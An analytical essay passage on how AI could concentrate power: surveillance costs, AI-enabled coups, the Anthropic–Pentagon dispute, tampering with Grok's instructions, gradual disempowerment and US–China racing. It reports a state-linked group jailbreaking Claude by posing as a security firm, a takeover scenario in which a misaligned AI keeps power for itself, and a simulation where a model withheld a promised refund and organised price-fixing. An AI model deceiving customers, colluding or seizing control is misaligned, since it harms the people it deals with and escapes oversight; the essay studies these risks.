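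| Cheap model, August 2025 | $0.05 | $71 million |
| Leading model, November 2025 | $5 | $7.1 billion |
| The 2025 cheap model reads everything, and the leading model rereads 1% | $0.05 and $5 | $142 million |

These figures leave out the models' written output, which costs more per token. GPT-5 nano's output cost $0.40 per million tokens. At that price, writing a 100-token note on every person every day would add only about $4 million a year.

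The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, needed far more people to do much less reading. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and about 180,000 informers in a country of about 16.4 million. Any of these staff or informers could have refused an order or warned a friend. At the same ratio, a country of 300 million would need 1.7 million staff and 3.3 million informers. Paying the staff alone $50,000 a year each would cost more than $80 billion, about 800 times the $100 million figure.

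The comparison overstates AI's advantage, since reading is only part of the work. A state must also obtain the messages, which encryption makes harder, and record and transcribe conversations. Informers could report what people said in a kitchen with no microphone. But much of the data already exists. A report for the US Director of National Intelligence, declassified in 2023, confirmed that American intelligence agencies buy commercial data on people, a category that includes records of their movements.

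Mistakes would be common too. In a country of 300 million, a filter that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of people would accuse three million. A government that cared about justice would have to check each case, but a repressive one might not mind the errors, because fear of a false accusation also discourages dissent.

### Loyalty that outlasts the ruler

Dictatorships also end when supporters change their minds, or when the dictator dies and the heirs fall out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. They compare this with scriptures and constitutions, which have helped religions and states last for centuries because people can copy the text unchanged. But people reinterpret those texts, whereas each copy of a saved model would interpret its instructions as the original did.

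Such a regime would still have weaknesses. Someone would have to decide whom the systems should obey after the ruler's death. A regime with foreign rivals would also have to update its systems and risk altering their loyalty, because a model that never changed would fall behind newer ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a world government could last an extremely long time partly because it would have no outside competitors.

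### What states have already done

The best evidence that AI can help a government keep power comes from China. "AI-tocracy" (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. In Xinjiang, a police computer system uses data on residents to pick out people for investigation. According to the China Cables, internal documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one part of the region in a single week of June 2017. The authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to internment camps, still relying on police to make the arrests and guards to run the camps.

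In a 2025 case, AI did more of the work itself. Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attacks succeeded against a small number of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and divided the attack into tasks that looked innocent individually. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work, so the operators still had to check its results.

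Outsiders can't easily verify this account, because Anthropic published little of the technical detail security researchers would need. If it is right, it illustrates how AI could enable a coup, since an operation that needs fewer skilled people has fewer who can refuse or leak. It also suggests that an outside supplier can act as a safeguard, because the group used another country's commercial product, and the company that made it noticed, closed the accounts and warned the victims. A state that ran its own model would not face that outside monitoring.

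### Amodei's ranking

In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranked the actors he feared might use powerful AI to seize or extend control. He considered each actor's access to AI, existing political power, and any record of repression.

He ranked the Chinese Communist Party first, because it combines advanced AI with an existing surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI industries came second. He wants them to have powerful AI so that they can defend themselves against autocracies, but fears that a few people could turn it against their own citizens, since the usual safeguards depend on a government needing many people's cooperation. He ranked undemocratic countries with large data centres third, since their governments could seize the centres. AI companies came last. They lack a state's legitimacy and means of coercion, but they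 control the most capable models and have daily contact with hundreds of millions of users.

Amodei has an interest in this ranking, which puts his Chinese competitors' government first and his own industry last. He acknowledged that it was awkward for the head of an AI company to discuss the danger from AI companies. The ranking also depends on which event one fears. China's ruling party already has no legal opposition, so AI would mainly help it stay in power and dominate other countries. A coup would change a democracy more, and the people best placed to carry one out there are its own leaders and the companies that supply them. Amodei proposed that democracies use AI for defence in every way that wouldn't make them more like their autocratic rivals. He said they should completely rule out mass surveillance of their own citizens.

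### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Within weeks, his company was in conflict with the US government over that limit. Claude was then the only AI model cleared for use on the military's classified networks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic sues Pentagon, Trump administration over "supply chain risk" designation*. In January 2026 the defence department asked for unrestricted use of Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

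The department said it couldn't let a private company dictate how it used its tools in an emergency. *Anthropic sues the Trump administration* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the department had also said it was not interested in using AI for either purpose. The two sides did not reach an agreement by the 27 February deadline, and President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually gives to firms with links to foreign adversaries. Meanwhile, CBS News reported that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran.

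OpenAI extended its own contract with the department to fill the gap. TechRadar's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over “supply chain risk” designation* reports that the company soon had to revise wording that would have permitted the uses Anthropic feared. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the deal, writing that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

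Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that she ruled for Anthropic in August and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the label in the case before it, and on 25 September upheld the label by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also found that the department had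 acted because of a contract term, not to punish Anthropic for its views on regulation.

The law firm Steptoe explains the difference in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California judge held that the law before her required a bad motive by the supplier, and that Anthropic had none. The Washington majority didn't dispute this, but read the other law as requiring only a reasonable judgement that the product might be unreliable. The dissenting judge thought that the other law also required malice.

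On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided, and the September ruling stood, so the label still barred the military and its contractors from using Claude. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

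The government has a serious argument, because a commander who relies on an AI system needs to know that it won't refuse in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, complains that a vendor in Anthropic's position "reserves control over lawful military uses". Voters didn't choose Amodei to set limits on the armed forces, and a different chief executive might set worse ones. None of these reports shows that the department was planning a coup or mass surveillance.

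Still, the dispute shows that when software replaces staff, the power to refuse an order passes from thousands of analysts and soldiers to the software's supplier. In this case the supplier objected, and the government banned it and turned to a competitor. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it could survive that. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have given in.

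The word "lawful" also offers less protection than it seems to. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* points out that legislators wrote the laws restricting government power without AI in mind. An agency may lawfully hold scattered records that no team of analysts could piece together, but AI can combine them into a detailed account of millions of people's lives.

### Could people still stop it?

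One objection is that using force will require people for a long time. Robots that could clear a city square or guard a prison don't exist in large numbers, and human crews launch, repair and supply today's drones. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could carry out a fully automated coup soon, but it is less reassuring about a partly automated one. Governments can automate offices years before they can automate infantry, and a ruler whose AI handles surveillance, administration and propaganda needs only enough loyal soldiers to hold a few key places. According to the earlier table, if each helper is 95 per cent likely to comply, reducing their number from 100 to 20 raises the chance that they all comply from less than 1 in 100 to more than 1 in 3.

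Another objection is that the plotters' opponents will have AI too. Journalists could use it to search millions of documents for evidence of corruption, and parliaments could use it to monitor the executive's systems. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* favours this kind of oversight, and notes that an AI monitor could be shown far more secret material than a human inspector, because its memory could be erased afterwards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one supplier's AI wouldn't compromise every system.

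These measures would help most against secret loyalties and exclusive access. They would do less against a president who controlled the state's systems openly, because an opposition with excellent AI might prove that he had broken the law and still have nobody to arrest him. The opposition may also get its AI too late, since legislatures and courts, according to the same essay, have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive has. If progress became ten times faster, a parliament that took a year to buy a monitoring system would fall as far behind as it would in ten years at today's pace.

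Courts and armies do resist, as Moscow and Seoul show. A judge in California ruled against the Pentagon even though the president had publicly attacked Anthropic, but her final ruling came almost six months after Hegseth applied the label. Courts also depend on officials to carry out their judgments, and AI might replace those officials. South Korea's parliament acted within hours, and it won because the soldiers there didn't use the force they had. If Yoon had commanded machines that obeyed every order, the members might never have been able to vote.

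Plotters would also have reason to fear the AI they use. To seize a country with it, they must give it control of weapons and communications, and they can no longer rely on human staff to keep it in check. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, it might keep the power for itself, turning an AI-enabled coup into an AI takeover. That risk ought to deter careful plotters, but people who attempt coups already risk prison or execution, and they might also believe that a rival would act first if they waited.

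## What could companies and organisations run by AI do?

An AI company could acquire some of a state's powers without anyone in it plotting a coup. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) trace this danger to internal deployment, which means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. They argue that a developer may keep its best systems to itself because a system that can do AI research may be worth more building its successor than answering customers' questions, and because selling it would also give competitors access to it. They expect developers to reserve a growing share of their most advanced systems for internal use, perhaps for as long as those systems are in use.

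In 2025 they had little evidence of this beyond a few cases, such as OpenAI using GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. There are more examples now. Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with an internal version of Claude, and OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra and then shelved its release. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had given its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and big technology companies, and had just added another 150 organisations. Safety was a reason for shelving Astra and for restricting Mythos, and developers still compete hard for paying customers, so they haven't withdrawn from the market in general. But in June Anthropic, a private company, was deciding which banks could use one of the world's best tools for finding holes in their software.

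Systems inside a company may also have fewer safeguards. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which never refuse a request and which companies don't offer to the public. If an employee could edit a system's standing instructions, they might tell it to serve the employee's own interests. A system that helps write its successor may have access to the company's code, computers and monitoring tools.

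To show how fast a hidden lead could grow, Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a developer needs only a third of the computing power to get the same performance a year later. They then suppose that AI researchers raise this to nine times a year. That is two threefold gains, so a year's normal progress would take six months. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles it. Tripling it would take a 27-fold gain each year, and a year's normal progress would then take four months. Because the gains come from software, outsiders who watch for new data centres or large chip purchases might notice nothing.

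A company in this position might match a state in intelligence analysis and cyberweapons without having to answer to voters. A few insiders could use these abilities in a coup. Stix and colleagues also think power could shift without anyone intending it, if governments came to depend on one company's AI for critical operations. The US government could ban Claude from military work because OpenAI was ready to replace it, but it would have had much less bargaining power with a sole supplier. Aguirre (2025) warns in *Keep the Future Human* that a handful of giant companies could absorb much of social and economic life, and that governments might then take over the companies, or the companies might in effect take over governments.

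For now, a government would win any open conflict with an AI company, because it can arrest the executives and cut off the electricity. A company could gain the upper hand only if the government failed to notice what the company was building or had come to depend on the company.

### Who changed Grok?

A change to the chatbot Grok is a small documented case of influence from inside a company. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the instructions that Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops Grok, had given it on the social network X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa even when users had asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that the unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific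 response on a political topic. Neowin reported that the change bypassed the company's normal review and that xAI did not disclose who made it.

A similar case had occurred in February. Stix and colleagues mention reports that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised change that time too.

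The change in May was too clumsy to go unnoticed for long. Someone who wanted to swing an election would do better to make Grok slightly favour one candidate, and only when users asked about the election. xAI responded by publishing Grok's instructions and tightening its review. Publishing them makes crude tampering easier to spot, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that someone had trained into the model. Review also doesn't help much when the company approves a bad change. xAI was already publishing the instructions that July, when Grok declared that it was Hitler. The company then removed one of those instructions. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (NPR, 2025) reports a machine-learning specialist's view that changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged the toxic replies.

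This shows that one person may be able to change what a widely used chatbot tells the public about politics, and that the public may never learn who did it. It doesn't establish that anyone at xAI was trying to gain power.

### What outside auditors will check

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the leading AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. From 2028 they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are following it.

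The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires developers to send the state's emergency agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries stay confidential. Auditors can see unredacted documents. They may not have a financial interest in the company or accept a fee that depends on the result. The public gets a summary of the findings and a copy of the report, from which the company may remove trade secrets and security details.

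But *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the auditors check each company against its own standards. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass. The fines are also small, at no more than $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even $3 million is at most 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for any company that has to hire an auditor. If AI progress became ten times faster, developers would make as much progress between quarterly summaries as they now make in two and a half years.

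The Act's definition of catastrophic risk is better suited to rogue AI than to ambitious people. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion of damage. The AI must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A company that quietly used its AI to sway legislators would fall outside this definition. An executive who ordered a cyberattack and supervised it closely would apparently fall outside it too, though he would still be breaking other laws. The Act does require developers to explain how they prevent insiders from making unauthorised changes to unreleased models. That might stop an employee from giving a model a secret loyalty, but perhaps not a chief executive who can authorise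 the change himself.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 applies nationally but is voluntary. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it, so a company that broke it would risk little except its reputation.

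### Companies with AI managers

A company might also hand its management to AI. The best evidence of how this works comes from small shops. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's office, where it chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. In about a month, the business's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Claude did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Later that year, reporters at the Wall Street Journal talked a similar system into giving away a PlayStation, and its business ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

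Newer models are much better at business. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulation of running a vending machine for a year, each model starts with $500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. It also promised a customer a refund and deliberately didn't pay it, and it organised price-fixing in a version with competing machines. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which partly invited this behaviour, though a real owner might give a similar instruction.

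Andon Labs has since put an AI agent in charge of a real shop in San Francisco, and the agent hired people to work there. Andon Labs is their legal employer. People likewise control the money that AI systems hold. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot on X. The chatbot then promoted a joke cryptocurrency, and its holdings rose to more than $1 million, but its creator kept control of them.

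Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors. Such laws conflict with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems contract and property rights. They do much less to stop an AI from running a business, because a company is already a legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could found an American limited liability company, put an AI in control of it through the operating agreement and then leave, so that the company had no human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this, but an owner who never overruled the AI would achieve much the same result.

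Firms like these could become important without breaking a law or winning a vote, just by growing faster than others. If they made up 1 per cent of an economy and grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest grew by 2 per cent, they would make up half of the economy after about 19 years.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if every AI system did what its users asked and nobody seized power. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The more important reason is that these systems can't work without people, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could.

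In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms therefore need people as workers and as customers. If AI becomes cheaper and better at most jobs, a firm that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. People then earn and spend less, so firms have less reason to make what people want. A growing share of the economy might instead serve AI operations, for example by building computers for other AI-run firms.

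States need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants an educated workforce and a willing army has reason to build schools and extend political rights. It also has to avoid angering the people it recruits its police from.

Cultures depend on people to pass them on. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them, which has limited how destructive ideologies can be. But AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another could sustain a harmful ideology without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, and their posts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney's persistence has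 done little harm, and people did most of the spreading, so it is only weak evidence of the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Losing influence in one of these areas makes it harder to keep influence in the others. People might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Companies that recognise the danger may still not slow down, because a company that did so alone would fall behind its competitors. Common Dreams quoted Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who noticed that Alexandr Wang had warned against a "handover" of society to AI without saying that Meta would slow down.

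Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome in which people are richer than today but have little say in what happens. In a worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, and humanity might even die out. Unlike the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom, their argument doesn't require an AI with lasting goals of its own, because competition between firms and between states would be enough.

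Labour's share of American GDP has hardly changed for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would be early evidence that the process had begun. Kulveit and colleagues would also track AI's share of GDP and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### A state that lives on AI firms

Suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to profits, and the government taxes both at 30 per cent. AI then triples output, while wages fall to 15.

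| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Profits | 40 | 285 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Revenue lost if a strike halves wages | 9 (30%) | 2.25 (2.5%) |
| Revenue lost if firms move half their profits abroad | 6 (20%) | 42.75 (47.5%) |

The government can now afford a generous basic income. If it pays out half of its revenue, people will have 55.5 units after tax, compared with 42 before, even if they own no shares. But 45 of those units will come from the government, which could survive a general strike with hardly any loss of revenue. The firms' threat to leave, however, has become much more serious. Workers have lost even more bargaining power than the table shows, because a strike in the old economy would have cut profits as well.

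The government's other incentives change too, even if nobody in it dislikes the public. Suppose that spending one unit on schools used to raise wages by five units, which brought in 1.5 units of tax. If the same spending now raises wages by only half a unit, it brings in 0.15 units of tax, and a finance minister would raise more revenue by building a power station for data centres.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that oil wealth did not generally make countries less democratic over the long run, though others disagree. Norway has stayed firmly democratic, but it had strong institutions before it found oil. Countries might therefore do better to secure their citizens' rights before governments stop relying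 on those citizens for revenue. Unlike an oil state, however, a state with enough AI might not need human soldiers and officials either.

### Votes, property and AI advisers

People would still have the vote, which can protect those who do no paid work. Most pensioners do none, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and even to tell them what the law was, and voters couldn't follow the details. Pensioners' votes also count because officials and police officers, who expect to retire one day themselves, would refuse to cancel an election, whereas AI that replaced them might not refuse.

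People could also live on income from property, including shares in AI firms, but shareholders might have little control over firms whose decisions they couldn't follow. The richest tenth of American households own close to 90 per cent of household-owned shares, so most people would need a large redistribution first. They would then rely on the state to protect what they had received, when the state had less reason to care what they thought.

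Trustworthy AI advisers are a more promising answer. If everyone had an adviser as capable as those that ministries and companies use, ordinary people could understand a complicated law, spot a threat to their interests and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society could still drift away from what people want even if each AI did its job faithfully. An honest adviser might correctly tell a manager that she must replace her staff with AI to save her firm. If every manager followed such advice, they could all end up with less influence than they wanted. But good advisers could help people negotiate rules that bind everyone, such as a tax on automation or a guaranteed public stake in AI firms. People will have the most bargaining power while employers and governments still need their work.

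The decline might also not be smooth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose influence. Mass unemployment might cause strikes and riots long before AI could run a country without human help, and a frightened government might then restrict automation or use AI to crush the protests. A government that restricted automation would also have to worry about foreign rivals that didn't, a fear that Kulveit and colleagues count among the main pressures on governments to adopt AI.

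## Could rivalry between states turn the transition violent?

Governments may have better reason to fear a rival country's AI than they had to fear most earlier technologies. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union successfully tested its own. But a country that was second to develop superintelligence might never catch up, because the leader could use its AI to improve everything else, including its weapons and its next AI.

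### How a one-year lead could grow

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the research group Forethought explains how a country's small head start might widen. National economies have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and when two countries grow at the same steady rate, the leader's relative advantage stays constant. But if AI and robots could do all the work that people do, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output. Growth could then keep getting faster, and the leader could pull further ahead.

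Suppose the leader's output after *t* years is 1/(10 − *t*). A rival follows the same path one year behind, so its output is 1/(11 − *t*). The leader therefore produces (11 − *t*)/(10 − *t*) times as much as the rival.

| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Ratio | Ratio if both grew by a steady 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
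| 8 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 9.9 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 11 | 1.1 |

The rival is never more than a year behind, but the leader achieves more and more in a year. Most of the gap opens in the last twelve months, so a government that waited for clear evidence would have little time to act on it. The formula gives infinite output in year 10, so real growth would have to slow before then. If it slowed in year 8, the lead would be unremarkable.

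Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Forethought acknowledges. Trade also weakens the argument, because countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output, couldn't outgrow the other countries if those countries traded among themselves, but a bloc of the United States and its allies might outgrow the rest.

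The most serious objection is that other countries would copy the leader. American AI companies could earn a lot by advising factories in Germany, for example, but the new robots would then be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop such copying. It would have to restrict chip exports and perhaps stop its own companies from selling AI abroad. Its rivals could easily take these measures as proof that it meant to dominate them.

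### Why a state might strike first

A state that expects to be much weaker later has reason to fight now, because it can't rely on a stronger rival's promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that foreign governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage. They might do so even while it was still deeply uncertain whether AI could provide such an advantage.

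Here is a rough version of the choice. Suppose the leader will come to dominate the state behind it with probability *q*. An attack on the leader's data centres would prevent this with probability *s*, but would start a major war with probability *w*. If such a war is *c* times as bad as being dominated, the attack pays when

*sq* > *wc*.

The table assumes that the attack has an even chance of working and a 5 per cent chance of starting a major war.

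| How bad is a major war? | The attack pays if the chance of domination is above |
|---|---|
| Half as bad as domination | 5% |
| Equally bad | 10% |
| 5 times as bad | 50% |
| 10 times as bad | It never pays |

The result depends heavily on how leaders compare the two disasters. Anyone who sincerely believed the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" would be in the first row. The leading state would probably get better at protecting its data centres as its technology improved, so an attack would be most likely to work early, when the evidence of danger was weakest.

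Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large the prize must be before such a strike pays. If the strike works with probability π, costs *I* to attempt and brings destruction *D* when it fails, the prize must be worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, that is about 12 if the strike has a 90 per cent chance of working, but 910 if the chance is only 10 per cent. A state with missiles that would survive an attack is therefore fairly safe. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, the loser cannot retaliate. Waiting doesn't protect the loser either, because the winner will dominate it if the winner controls its AI, and both will be ruined if not.

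This assumes that AGI would make the loser's nuclear weapons useless. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines or shoot down every missile. But James Fearon argues, in an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if a superintelligence made them. If he is right, the country in second place could still deter an attack and would have much less reason to strike first.

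Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that anyone would strike. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a cyberattack might not stop a large AI programme. Both leading countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks harmless. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but let China test a bomb in 1964. Still, Rendall and colleagues think leaders might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which the two countries might fight over anyway.

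### Could threats of sabotage keep the peace?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of attack could itself prevent a race for dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is the Meta executive who has since warned about losing control of AI.

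One argument is that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival controls it. Each state therefore has reason to disable any project that might produce one. If every state knows this, none will try to build one, because each will expect its rivals to wreck the project before it is finished.

They argue that data centres are vulnerable enough to make the threat credible. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it. Attackers could start with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then to missiles and finally to a wider conflict.

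Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. An AI inspector might be able to confirm that a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for ever. They hope countries can eventually develop superintelligence slowly and together, and share the benefits.

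They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the dangerous capabilities and nobody could verify that everyone had stopped. They also oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because China could see it from space and would respond before it succeeded. They deny advocating attacks.

It isn't clear what would trigger an attack. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual, and a state could approach superintelligence in steps that each seemed too small to justify an attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI are, or how severely a country would respond to an attack on its AI infrastructure.

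AI progress is also hard to observe. Software improvements can't be counted by spies the way missiles can, and even a developer's own tests may mislead it, so a rival might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many kinds of sabotage. This helps the saboteur but weakens the deterrent, because sabotage can't deter a state that doesn't know it happened. A state might also mistake an accidental failure for an enemy attack.

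Another danger is escalation. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the deterrent threat would depend entirely on missiles. They still consider deterrence promising because it would slow both sides down, but they expect it only to delay progress.

Deterrence also works only if leaders believe in it. In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead," and President Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins," using his administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). Neither man sounded as if he expected China to sabotage an American attempt to win.

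Some strategists would do without the threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* instead proposes mutual restraint and reassurance, along with greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, focus on resilience. They want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever advanced AI brings, including attacks by AI-equipped enemies, without trying to win the race or slow it. One benefit is that a government needn't know how close its rival is. But resilience may not be enough if a decisive advantage is possible.

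### How racing makes each danger worse

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of a race between the United States and China: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of AI. Fear of losing drives both countries to go faster, which makes war and loss of control more likely.

Racing makes war more likely partly by speeding up military automation, which leaves people less time to think in a crisis. A country that feared a surprise attack might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of that decision. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in which the developments of the century from 1925 to 2025 happen in a single decade. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part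 in the negotiations, wrote that if the participants had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

Racing makes loss of control more likely because unsafe AI is quicker to build than safe AI. Countries in a race spend less on safety research, share less of it and keep more secrets. Those willing to skip precautions may also finish first. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control rather than fall behind. If two countries each took an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19 per cent. A 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times the three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set as the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere.

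Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could use part of its lead to make AI safe. The argument has some merit, since a six-month delay is less risky for a country that is a year ahead than for one that is a week ahead. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, the plan requires China to let America win, and America to use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned.

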